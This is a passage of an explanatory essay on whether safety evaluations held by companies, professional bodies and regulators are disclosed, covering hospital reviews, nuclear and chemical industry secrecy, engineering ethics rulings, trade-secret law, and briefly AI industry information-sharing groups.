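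Luedtke's reason for refusing would justify hiding almost any bad result, since the most alarming findings do the most harm to an airline's business. The pilots' anonymity was a legitimate concern, because they had spoken frankly after being promised confidentiality, but NASA could protect it by redacting the data. The public saw the data only because a reporter knew the survey existed, persisted for over a year and had a news agency to publicise the refusal.

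### What publication costs and what it changes

Publication costs money and can help competitors. Sponsors have to prepare the results tables, and agencies must pay staff to redact documents. A registered trial shows rivals which drug a company is testing and for what disease. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, told BioSpace that public criticism can lower the value of small biotechnology companies, for which one rejected drug may be most of the business. Investors in such a company also have the most to lose from a misleading press release, so part of the loss in value corrects an inflated price.

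Disclosure is less likely to discourage testing of medicines and pesticides than of industrial chemicals. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States, or a new pesticide in the EU, without submitting studies, so it cannot avoid publication by not testing. It might still skip an optional trial of an old drug for a new use.

Some evidence suggests that registering trials makes reporting more honest. In a 2015 study in *PLOS ONE*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. After that, only two of 25 did. Researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance can no longer pick whichever one turns out well. But better routine care over the same decades would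 also have made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

In a 2022 *PLOS Medicine* paper, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Journals had accurately reported only 11 per cent of the trials with negative results for 12 older drugs, and 47 per cent for four newer ones approved from 2008 onwards. Despite this large improvement, more than half of the negative trials of the newer drugs were still unpublished or reported more favourably than in the FDA's reviews.

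There is less evidence on the effect of publishing the FDA's letters. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thinks companies now give more detail when the agency turns them down, and Disc Medicine published its letter alongside its own announcement. But Baral had not seen anyone measure the change, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Researchers could measure it by repeating the 2015 comparison on the letters released since then, and they would no longer have to work at the FDA to get them.

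## Reports held by professional and industry bodies

A drug company has to send its evidence to the FDA, which can then publish or withhold it. Other safety evaluations may never be shared outside the private body that holds them. For example, physicians inspect a troubled hospital department for their royal college, nuclear engineers assess another company's reactor, and chemical makers share the cost of an animal study through their trade association.

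Professional and industry bodies often hold evaluations that have no equivalent elsewhere. Only a fellow specialist can judge some work, and a hospital may show a colleague what it would not show an inspector. Hospitals give accreditors access because they need accreditation. Companies that make the same chemical all need to know whether it causes cancer, and a joint study costs each of them less than a separate one.

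Few disclosure laws bind professional and industry bodies directly. Section 8(e) of TSCA covers chemical businesses but not their trade associations, and OSHA's access rule covers employers. Freedom of information laws cover public agencies, but not Britain's medical royal colleges, which are charities. Anyone who wants a report usually has to ask one of the body's clients or members, who may have promised to keep it confidential.

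### Britain's medical royal colleges

The royal colleges train specialist doctors and set standards of care. A hospital worried about a department or a surgeon can commission an "invited review" from one of them. At the Royal College of Surgeons of England, the review team is typically two senior surgeons and a lay person, who spend two or three days talking to staff in confidence and reading documents (*RCS England statement on Panorama*, 2021).

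A hospital largely controls the report that a medical royal college writes after an invited review. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *A framework of operating principles for managing invited reviews within healthcare* (2022), the colleges' joint guidance, normally allows only a chief executive, a medical or nursing director, or the body that pays for the service to request a review. The hospital must accept responsibility for the review and cover the college against legal claims. Staff take part voluntarily, and the college shares information with outsiders only in specified circumstances.

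A maternity scandal in north-west England led to pressure to disclose these reviews. Kirkup (2015), in *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation*, found that different care at Furness General Hospital would have been expected to save 11 babies and one mother. The trust that ran the hospital had commissioned an outside review from Dame Pauline Fielding, whose draft of March 2010 described dysfunctional relationships among staff and poor oversight of care. The trust was then applying for foundation status, which would give it more independence. Monitor, the regulator responsible, approved the application that September but did not receive Fielding's report until April 2011. Kirkup concluded that the trust had probably suppressed the report, at least partly on purpose.

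The report's limited circulation also left an error uncorrected. The trust had told Fielding not to investigate five serious incidents from 2008, yet the report described them as apparently coincidental. The regional health authority mistook this for a finding and used it to reassure the Department of Health.

Kirkup recommended that every National Health Service (NHS) board have a duty to report openly the findings of any external investigation and to notify regulators promptly. He also wanted trusts to register all reviews of suspected service failures with Monitor and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects English hospitals. The colleges responded with guidance in 2016, but the government did not turn the recommendation into a law requiring trusts to disclose reviews. In *NHS Trusts*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Dorries (2020) said that trusts "are asked"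 to give the CQC details of recent reviews and their main outcomes.

The colleges strengthened their guidance in 2022. If a review finds a risk to patients, the hospital should publish a summary with the reasons for the review, the conclusions and what it has done about them. It should also share the report with the regulators and with the staff who took part. If the hospital fails to deal with a serious risk or to tell the regulator, the college must tell the regulator itself. About twice a year, the colleges also tell regulators which reviews have taken place.

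Journalists have used freedom of information requests to check whether hospitals follow the guidance. The table compares two counts by HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, with one by the BBC's *Panorama* programme.

| Count | Reviews | Published |
|---|---|---|
| HSJ, 2016 to 2019 | At least 70 traced | More than 60 were not |
| BBC, the five years to 2021 | 111 traced, 80 supplied | 16 of the 80 |
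| HSJ, from April 2020 to early 2025 | At least 49 traced | Six in a meaningful way |

The earliest figures come from HSJ, which also reported that the CQC had begun asking trusts for copies of final reports in July 2018. The BBC's *Unpublished hospital patient safety reports exposed* found potential or actual safety concerns in 65 of the 80 reports it obtained. Hospitals had shared 26 of the 80 in full with a regulator. In another 22 cases, the regulator had seen only part of the report or knew only that the review existed, and it apparently knew nothing of the remaining 32. The colleges told the BBC they had carried out about 260 reviews in the same period, so the hospitals' replies were far from complete.

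Some of the secrecy is justified. Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital (2020) refused a public request for college reviews because its only one concerned an individual's practice, and releasing it would probably have identified people. But a hospital can usually summarise a review of a whole department without naming anyone. The most recent count, reported by HSJ (2025), suggests that the stronger guidance made little difference to publication, although some of the reviews counted predate it.

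The guidance may have done more for regulators. In June 2021, weeks after the BBC's programme, HSJ (2021) reported that the colleges were in advanced talks about notifying the CQC routinely, and the 2022 guidance included this. Routine notification might have mattered at the Royal Liverpool Hospital. In 2015 the Royal College of Physicians reviewed a unit there for patients with inflamed blood vessels and called for a check "without delay" on the treatment of everyone seen in the previous two years. Eighteen months later the hospital had checked fewer than a quarter of about 400 patients. Among 26 on powerful drugs, it found that two had received them inappropriately, four had possibly excessive doses, and three had died while suffering side effects. The college threatened to tell the CQC but did not, and the regulator knew only that a review had taken place.

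The colleges publish pooled results. The Royal College of Physicians' *Learning from invited reviews 2014–2021* (2022) breaks down the college's roughly 70 reviews by region and type of client. Other hospitals can learn from common problems, but patients cannot use such a document to find out about a particular ward.

### Two versions of one report

In June 2016 senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital suspected that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was harming babies. The medical director, Ian Harvey, commissioned a review from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health. In 2023 a jury convicted Letby of murdering seven babies there, a verdict that her lawyers dispute.

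Harvey wanted to know why more babies were dying, but the college was offering to examine how the unit was run. Most of the reviewers learned of the doctors' suspicions only on the first morning, 1 September. They discussed abandoning the review but carried on, and did not advise the hospital to call the police. In its *Written Closing Submissions* (2025) to the public inquiry into the case, the RCPCH accepts that the review should never have taken place.

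The college then produced a full report and a redacted one. The full version wrongly stated that the doctors' suspicions rested solely on "gut feeling". Sue Eardley, who ran the college's review service, asked Harvey to show it to the two lead doctors. He told her that they had seen it, but he had shown them only the redacted version, so they could not correct the error, and he passed the error on to the hospital's board. The college now says that there should have been only one version, and that concerns about staff confidentiality should not have outweighed the babies' safety. This account comes from the college itself, which has an interest in sharing the blame with Harvey but admits serious mistakes of its own.

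The college did not contact a regulator because its guide left any action to the client. The guide also allowed the college to report directly if the client's response was inadequate, but the college did not do so. The hospital received the report at the end of November 2016 and called the police in May 2017.

The inquiry published its findings in September 2026. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a law firm's summary, reports that parents learned of the review through the press and that managers' concern for the hospital's reputation contributed to the delay in calling the police. According to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, the inquiry also concluded that an external review is no substitute for a police referral when staff suspect deliberate harm.

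### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that an accident at another company's plant could close their own. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to evaluate each plant about every two years. It commissions the evaluations, owns the reports and decides who sees them. The operators fund INPO and receive the results.

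INPO also voluntarily gave reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. According to Cowen's case summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, it did so on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, asked for a series of these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information.

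The lawsuit lasted eight years, and the US Department of Justice describes it as exceptionally complicated. A trial judge ruled for the NRC because disclosure would make it harder for the agency to obtain such information. After two appeals, the full D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals decided the case for the NRC in August 1992.

The court adopted a broad rule that lets an agency withhold commercial information a company or group volunteers, as long as the provider would not customarily release it to the public. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* notes that INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees, which helps to explain the ruling. Information that a company had to submit remained subject to a stricter test until the Supreme Court set a new test for confidential business information in 2019.

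Under the ruling, an agency can order a company to hand over a report, and risk getting a less frank one, or accept a voluntary copy that the public cannot see. Critical Mass objected that agencies and industries could use voluntary submission to keep information secret. The majority replied that the act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Four judges dissented, including the future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

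Withholding INPO's reports does less harm than withholding a royal college review, because the NRC has inspectors at every operating plant and publishes their findings. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, the college's report was the main outside assessment of the neonatal unit for months, and parents had no equivalent of the NRC's findings to read.

### Patient-safety organisations and hospital accreditors

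The US Congress has made some safety findings secret by law. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 followed a 1999 estimate by the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, that medical errors killed at least 44,000 people a year in American hospitals. The act created patient-safety organisations, which are private bodies on a federal list. They collect analyses of errors from hospitals and other providers, compare them and give advice.

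The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes safety analyses privileged if a hospital produces them for a patient safety organisation, or if the organisation produces them from information hospitals send it. Patients suing the hospital usually cannot obtain these analyses, and neither can people making freedom of information requests. The organisation can publish lessons with the identifying details removed, but it normally needs the consent of every hospital or doctor identified in an analysis before releasing it. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an analysis that identifies them can be fined.

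This privilege can also apply against regulators. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold reports of medication errors from the state agency that licenses pharmacists, because it had prepared them for its patient-safety organisation. The act does not cover the underlying facts, such as a patient's medical record, or records that a hospital keeps for another purpose. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's highest court ruled that a hospital could not withhold such records by sending them to a patient-safety organisation.

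Most American hospitals seek accreditation by paying a private body, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them. Passing generally satisfies Medicare's safety conditions. The accreditor sends its report to the hospital, and the federal health department can obtain a copy, but federal law forbids the department to disclose it unless it relates to enforcement action. Hospitals may publish the reports themselves but seldom have reason to.

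State officials inspect hospitals that have no accreditor, and the public can read the resulting reports. Patients can therefore often learn more about the failings of a small rural hospital than about those of a famous teaching hospital, unless a complaint has also brought state inspectors to the teaching hospital. In April 2017 the Medicare agency proposed requiring accreditors to publish their reports. It withdrew the proposal that August because the requirement might have appeared to evade the statutory ban.

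### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make the plastic PVC. In 1970 Pier Luigi Viola, a doctor at an Italian plant owned by the Belgian company Solvay, reported tumours in rats that had breathed the gas at 30,000 parts per million. Most workers breathed far less than that, so a group of European companies paid Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, to test lower doses. By late 1972 Maltoni had found angiosarcoma, a rare cancer that starts in the blood vessels, in the livers of rats exposed to 250 parts per million, half the concentration American rules allowed workers to breathe.

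The Manufacturing Chemists' Association, the leading American trade body for the industry, was planning a study of its own and wanted to see the European one. In October 1972 the Americans agreed not to disclose the results without the European companies' consent. Scientists from American companies saw the findings in Bologna in January 1973. Later that month the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches workplace hazards, publicly asked for information about vinyl chloride so that it could recommend a new exposure limit.

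The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner told the rest of the story in *Deceit and Denial* (2002), using company papers that emerged in lawsuits. In February 1973 a manager at Union Carbide, one of the manufacturers, advised that the industry should not volunteer information about the European project to NIOSH but could not deny knowing about it if asked. The next month an internal memo acknowledged a moral obligation not to withhold such information from the government, and warned that silence might look like evidence of an illegal conspiracy.

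The association's representatives met NIOSH officials on 17 July 1973. They discussed Viola's published work at 30,000 parts per million but did not tell the officials, who were unaware of it, that Maltoni had found liver cancer at 250 parts per million. Afterwards the Union Carbide manager reported that the meeting had reduced the chance of hasty action by NIOSH.

In January 1974 another manufacturer, B.F. Goodrich, told NIOSH that three workers at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. The disease is so rare that three cases at one plant were very unlikely to be coincidence. Maltoni described the rat results at a public hearing in February. OSHA cut the limit to 50 parts per million in April as an emergency measure, and later that year adopted a permanent limit of 1 part per million.

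A 1975 report by the biochemist John Edsall for the American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that the secrecy had left tens of thousands of workers exposed without warning for perhaps two years. That estimate seems too long for the American companies, which had joined the agreement about 15 months before Goodrich came forward. Angiosarcoma takes many years to develop, so most workers who later died of it had probably breathed the gas long before 1972. But each month of secrecy added to their exposure, and the companies knew that NIOSH was writing a new limit at the time.

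Chemical companies facing lawsuits over vinyl chloride later hired another historian, Philip Scranton, who accused Markowitz and Rosner of misreading the documents. The companies could fairly say that the Europeans owned the study and had required the Americans to keep it secret. But that does not explain why the Americans gave NIOSH an incomplete account instead of pressing for permission to give a full one.

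Under section 8(e), which became law in 1976, every American manufacturer that saw the Bologna results would have had to inform EPA. The agency's guidance lists no exemption for promises of secrecy.

### When a client tells an engineer to keep quiet

Evaluators have duties of their own. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, requires engineers to put public safety first. It also forbids them to reveal a client's information without consent, unless the law or the code itself authorises or requires it. The society's Board of Ethical Review decides how these rules apply together in opinions it publishes on anonymised cases.

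In Case 76-4, a company hired an engineer, Doe, to study the waste it discharged into a body of water. Doe concluded that the discharge would push the water below the state's legal standard and that a remedy would be expensive. Doe told the company this before writing anything down. The company paid in full, ended the contract and instructed Doe not to produce a written report. Doe then learned that the company had presented data at a public hearing to show that it met the standard. The board decided that Doe had an ethical duty to report the findings to the authority.

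In case 89-7, the owner of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure before a sale and required the report to remain confidential. The structure was sound, but the owner mentioned electrical and mechanical faults that broke safety codes. The engineer realised that the faults could injure the tenants, warned the owner and noted the conversation briefly in the report, but did not tell anyone else. The board ruled that the engineer had acted unethically and should have informed the public authorities despite the confidentiality agreement.

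Under these rulings, engineers must respect a client's confidentiality even when they dislike the client's decision, unless people could be hurt and the client will not act. Even then, the engineer's duty is to report to the authority concerned, not to the press. In case 82-2, an engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer, found only minor faults, and sent a copy of the report to the seller's agent. The board considered this unethical because the buyer had paid for the report and nobody was in danger.

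By the board's reasoning, an engineer at the July 1973 meeting should have told NIOSH about the Bologna rat findings. But the board's opinions are advisory. The society's main sanction is expulsion, and an expelled member can keep working. State licensing boards have more power and often have similar rules. An engineer who speaks out still risks losing the client or the job, or losing a lawsuit over the contract. The code is most useful to an engineer who already wants to report and needs a professional reason.

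British doctors who review hospitals are also bound by professional codes, which can limit the confidentiality they offer to staff, as the colleges' guidance acknowledges. The Countess of Chester reviewers included doctors and a nurse with duties to protect patients, yet they left the decision about disclosure to the hospital that had commissioned them. Giving the duty to disclose to a named body, as the 2022 guidance does, is more reliable than expecting one reviewer to act against the rest of the team.

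### Whether confidentiality makes people candid

Professional bodies usually defend secrecy by arguing that staff will admit mistakes to a colleague only if the conversation stays private. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges gives this as its reason for confidential reviews, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a version of the argument in INPO's case. The claim is plausible, since a nurse who criticises a surgeon has to keep working with them.

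The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best example in favour of confidential reviews. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed much of the industry's improvement after Three Mile Island to INPO, whose private ratings put heavy pressure on chief executives. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the same period. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement cannot be credited to confidential reviews alone.

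Confidential criticism also failed when a company could ignore it. INPO had warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about poor standards at its Peach Bottom plant. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO sent the board a scathing assessment early in 1988, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees thought INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it, and Peach Bottom supports that view.

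American hospitals allow a rough comparison between confidential inspections by private accreditors and public inspections by state officials. In a 2018 *BMJ* study of about 4,400 hospitals, Miranda Lam and colleagues found that accredited hospitals did not have meaningfully lower death rates than state-inspected ones, though they had slightly fewer readmissions. The two groups differ in size and location, and the study was not designed to test secrecy, but its results give no sign that confidential inspections make patients much safer.

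Aviation shows that a body can protect people who report safety problems and still publish their reports. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has received more than two million reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers and others. The FAA generally does not penalise an accidental violation that someone reports within ten days. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then puts many of the reports in a public database. NASA later fought to withhold its own survey of pilots, however.

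Publishing results by name can do harm. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon in the early 1990s. The economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues found in 2003 that hospitals responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. This is a reason to choose carefully what to measure and whom to name, and perhaps to withhold scores for individuals, but it is not a reason to hide the fact that a review found a danger.

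In the Countess of Chester case, confidentiality failed in its purpose of protecting candour. The doctors spoke candidly on the first morning, but secrecy then protected the managers from them by hiding an inaccurate account of what they had said. In the vinyl chloride case, Maltoni was counting tumours in rats, so there was no candour to protect. The argument that confidentiality protects candour is strongest for interview notes and much weaker for conclusions and measurements.

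A sensible rule would therefore let the hospital keep interview notes and names confidential, but require it to publish the reason for the review, its conclusions and the action it had taken. The regulator would receive the full report. The colleges already ask for nearly all of this in their guidance. The guidance is weak, though, because the hospital decides whether to publish the summary and faces no penalty if it doesn't.

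### AI industry groups

AI developers have begun to form similar bodies. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a member-funded non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined the next year.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or steal models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Members can warn each other, for example, about a technique that gets around a model's refusal to discuss biological weapons. Publishing the details could help attackers, so secrecy is better justified here than it was for the Bologna results.

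The Forum mostly publishes briefs and technical reports on methods, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and when developers should run their tests. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. But it does not routinely publish the warnings that members exchange or comparative test results for their models, so the public has to rely on what each company discloses about its own products.

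Another industry group has published safety grades for named models without giving away the test. MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, released a benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It measures how often chatbots give unacceptable answers to prompts about hazards such as violent crime, suicide and weapons. MLCommons kept many of the prompts secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. The benchmark does not cover the most dangerous capabilities, for which even a score might tell an attacker which model to try.

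Sharing within an industry can still leave regulators uninformed. If one Forum member learned from another that a widely used safeguard had a serious flaw, both could fix their own models, while a hospital using a model from a company outside the Forum might hear nothing. The chemical association's members also shared information efficiently among themselves. A rule agreed before any bad result arrives would help if it required members to report a serious danger to a named government body within a fixed number of days, even if the details are not made public.

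## Deciding what may be left out: trade secrets and dangerous details

A holder that must disclose an evaluation can usually first remove passages that a competitor could profit from or that someone could use to hurt people. These two reasons for removal need different tests.

If a trade secret gets out, the holder bears the loss. A regulator can ask whether the information is really secret, how much a competitor would gain from it, and whether readers can follow the safety finding without it. The regulator has to be sceptical of the holder's claims, because the holder benefits from exaggerating the loss. If the regulator releases too much, compensation can repair some of the damage.

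Publishing dangerous details can harm the public. Instructions for defeating a chlorine plant's alarms, for example, may have no commercial value, but they cannot be recalled once they are online. A regulator has to ask how much the details would add to what an attacker can already find, and whether the people at risk need them to protect themselves. The decision also depends on who would receive the details, since an engineer who can repair the alarms should see the instructions.

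### Rules that protect the product but not the safety finding

Section 14 of TSCA requires EPA to keep confidential business information secret if a company has properly claimed it. The section makes an exception for health and safety studies of any chemical that is on the market, or for which the act requires testing or advance notice to EPA. Even when releasing these studies, EPA may not disclose details that reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

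Companies and campaigners disagreed about where a study ends. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) set out four kinds of information that may appear in a study document without being part of the study:

- the name of the company, and of the laboratory if it belongs to the company or is closely affiliated with it;
- internal code names for the chemical;
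- the names of laboratory staff, and private information about people who took part;
- marketing plans, costs and other financial data.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, arguing that a "study" means the whole document and that these gaps would make it harder for the public to judge how reliable a study was. The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The court reasoned that Congress had defined a study by what it examines, the effects of a chemical, so the term covers the evaluation and the data behind it, and does not extend to other facts just because readers would find them useful.

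That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it leaves readers worse off, because a company can hide the laboratory's name only when the company and the laboratory are connected, which is when readers have most reason to want to know it.

The D.C. Circuit also held that TSCA permits EPA to publish most non-confidential information but does not require it to. Congress listed the categories that EPA must publish, such as risk evaluations. EPA's failure to post substantial-risk notices after 2019 was therefore hard to challenge under TSCA, even though the notices contained studies that companies could not keep secret.

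When a company claims confidentiality, one of its officials must certify that the company has protected the information, that no other federal law requires its release, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that competitors could not easily work it out from the product. For most claims, the company must also explain what the harm would be and why it is likely. If the information already appears in a patent or a safety data sheet, the company must explain why it is still secret. To keep a chemical's name secret, the company must supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as it can.

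EPA must rule within 90 days on claims to keep secret the name of a chemical already on the market, and on at least a quarter of other claims. Most claims expire after ten years, but a company can renew them any number of times if it can still justify them. Companies do not have to justify their initial claims for manufacturing processes, mixture proportions, customer names or sales figures, and these claims have no fixed expiry date.

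In an emergency, EPA must give a valid trade secret to a doctor, nurse or firefighter who asks for it and reasonably believes they need it. They can sign any confidentiality agreement afterwards. EPA must also disclose a secret if that is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, without considering the cost to the company. It normally gives the company 15 working days' notice, but doesn't have to if the danger is imminent and substantial.

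Chemical companies won one point in the same lawsuit. Under EPA's rule, a manufacturer could lose secrecy for a chemical's identity if a customer that knew the chemical only by its public code number failed to claim secrecy. The court struck down that part of the rule because the customer could not defend the secrecy of an identity it did not know.

American pesticide law also treats safety findings differently from product details. According to the US Department of Justice, litigation over the meaning of "trade secret" had effectively prevented EPA from disclosing pesticide safety data, so Congress changed the law in 1978. The law, as published on govinfo, now makes available the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a pesticide that is or has been registered. The main exceptions cover manufacturing, quality control, and the inert ingredients added to the active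 one.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) describes a 1978 law as generally authorising disclosure of safety data even where this might reveal trade secrets. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on its data, argued that the government was taking its property. According to Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the Court agreed that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property but upheld the law. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell their products. Companies that had submitted data between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, might be entitled to compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

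Under this reasoning, a government can make disclosure a condition of selling a dangerous product. It has less power over a company that abandons a pesticide before registration, because the disclosure rule does not cover tests of that pesticide.

Congress was also concerned that a foreign rival could use Monsanto's studies to get its own product approved abroad. It therefore barred EPA from knowingly giving unpublished data to foreign or multinational pesticide makers or their agents, though a farmworker, for example, can still read the full findings. EPA keeps this restriction in place when it uses the same data to regulate a chemical under TSCA.

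### Rules that protect whatever a firm keeps private

If no special statute makes a study public, a request for it falls under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

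The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the figures were confidential. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. The three other justices would also have required that disclosure genuinely harm the owner's business.

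This legal test favors companies that consistently hide bad results. If an American agency had held the report on Arconic's failed test of its cassette panels, the company's "VERY CONFIDENTIAL" email would have helped keep the result from the public, even though the report contained no recipe a competitor could copy.

Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act bars EPA from using the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information to refuse a request for a health and safety study that the section opens to disclosure. Since 2016, an agency that withholds information under the exemption must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which partly restores the older test of competitive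 harm. But the court still let the FDA withhold details of clinical trials of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

### A rule that slows the agency down

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts the release of information about a named product even if it contains no trade secrets. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission releases information that would identify a manufacturer, it must normally send the company a summary and allow at least 15 days for comments. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and the release is fair. If the company objects but the commission decides to go ahead, the company has at least five more days to ask a court to stop the release.

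In 1980 the Supreme Court held that these steps also apply to freedom of information requests. The case concerned accident reports about television sets, which consumer groups had requested in 1974.

The limits on disclosure are stricter for a company's own report of a possible defect under section 15(b). The commission generally cannot release the report unless it has started formal proceedings, accepted a corrective settlement, obtained the company's consent, or found that public health and safety require disclosure. A company can therefore file within 24 hours, as the law requires, and parents who own the product may still not learn of the possible defect.

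There is a fair argument for checking accident reports before release, since they vary in quality and a false one can ruin a sound product, but checking also delays accurate information. In 2019 the commission mistakenly gave the magazine *Consumer Reports* data that identified manufacturers. On 5 April, Fisher-Price and the commission warned parents about ten deaths involving the Rock 'n Play, a sloping infant sleeper, but did not recall it. On 8 April the magazine linked the sleeper to 32 deaths, and on 12 April Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of them.

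The commission's public database, opened in 2011, is a better compromise. The commission sends each qualifying consumer complaint to the manufacturer and normally publishes it ten working days later, with the company's reply beside it if the company wants.

### Emissions and proof of harm in the European Union

EU law generally weighs commercial harm against the public interest in disclosure. Under a 2006 regulation, however, the public interest automatically prevails over commercial interests if the information relates to emissions into the environment. In the glyphosate cases, the EU courts interpreted this rule broadly.

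On 7 March 2019, the EU's General Court ruled against EFSA in two cases about access to glyphosate studies. In *Tweedale v EFSA*, Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner on toxic chemicals, had asked for two studies that regulators had used to set a safe daily intake. In *Hautala and Others v EFSA*, Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament had asked for cancer studies. EFSA had given them raw data and findings but not the sections that described the methods and discussed the results. It argued that laboratory studies of animals did not concern emissions. The court disagreed because farmers spray glyphosate deliberately, so its release is not hypothetical. It also reasoned that the public has a right to information about the effects of emissions as well as their quantities, and that people need enough of a study to check whether the regulator's conclusion was right.

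The emissions rule does not cover everything about a sprayed chemical. Less than four months earlier, the same court had let the European Commission withhold information about glyphosate's manufacturing process and composition. The European courts thus distinguished, much as section 14 of TSCA does, between how a company makes a product and what the product does.

Medicines are a different case from pesticides, because they are taken by patients rather than sprayed on fields. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. When another company asked for the clinical study report, the EMA decided to release it with limited redactions. PTC objected that the whole report was confidential.

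In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that clinical study reports are confidential. A company must explain how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm it, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable. PTC had not done this for the passages the EMA wanted to release. The court reached the same result that day for toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

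Eteplirsen and Translarna treat the same disease, but American and European courts ruled differently on disclosing their trial reports. This is partly because the FDA and the EMA differed in what they proposed to release, but the burden of proof probably explains more of the difference. An American company can largely establish protection by showing that it customarily keeps the information secret, while a European company must justify each passage it wants to redact.

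### Accident scenarios in reading rooms

American plants that hold large quantities of listed toxic or flammable chemicals must file a risk management plan with EPA. The plan includes an estimate of how far harm from a worst-case accident could spread and how many people live within that distance. The first plans were due in June 1999, and EPA intended to put them online.

The FBI and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search a national database of accident scenarios for the plant that would endanger the most people. Congress restricted access in August 1999, and EPA and the Justice Department issued rules a year later. Anyone can read the scenarios on paper in one of at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors must show photo identification and sign in, and they can take notes but cannot make copies. Each month they may see scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country,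 as well as those for plants that could affect the area where they live or work.

These limits fit the danger fairly well. A neighbour needs to know about one plant, or perhaps three, while an attacker choosing a target would want to rank thousands. The scenario for a single plant reveals much less than such a ranking, since anyone can see the tanks from the road.

The restriction still burdens people living nearby. They have to know that a scenario exists, travel to a federal office during working hours and copy the figures by hand. They cannot bring an official copy to a council meeting about a new school. The 1999 law partly made up for this by requiring most plants to hold a public meeting about their plans within six months, but families who moved in later missed these meetings.

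The population figure in a scenario counts everyone in a circle around the plant, but the wind would carry a toxic cloud in one direction. A newspaper that printed the figure without explanation could frighten people unnecessarily, which is a reason to explain the scenario rather than withhold it.

Texas went further in 2014, a year after a fertiliser plant exploded in the town of West and killed 15 people. Attorney General Greg Abbott ruled that a state agency could withhold its lists of the chemicals stored at each plant because terrorists might use the lists. He suggested that residents could drive around and ask the companies, but television reporters who tried this were turned away. This restriction is harder to defend, because a list of stored chemicals is less useful to an attacker than a casualty estimate and at least as useful to a firefighter or a neighbour.

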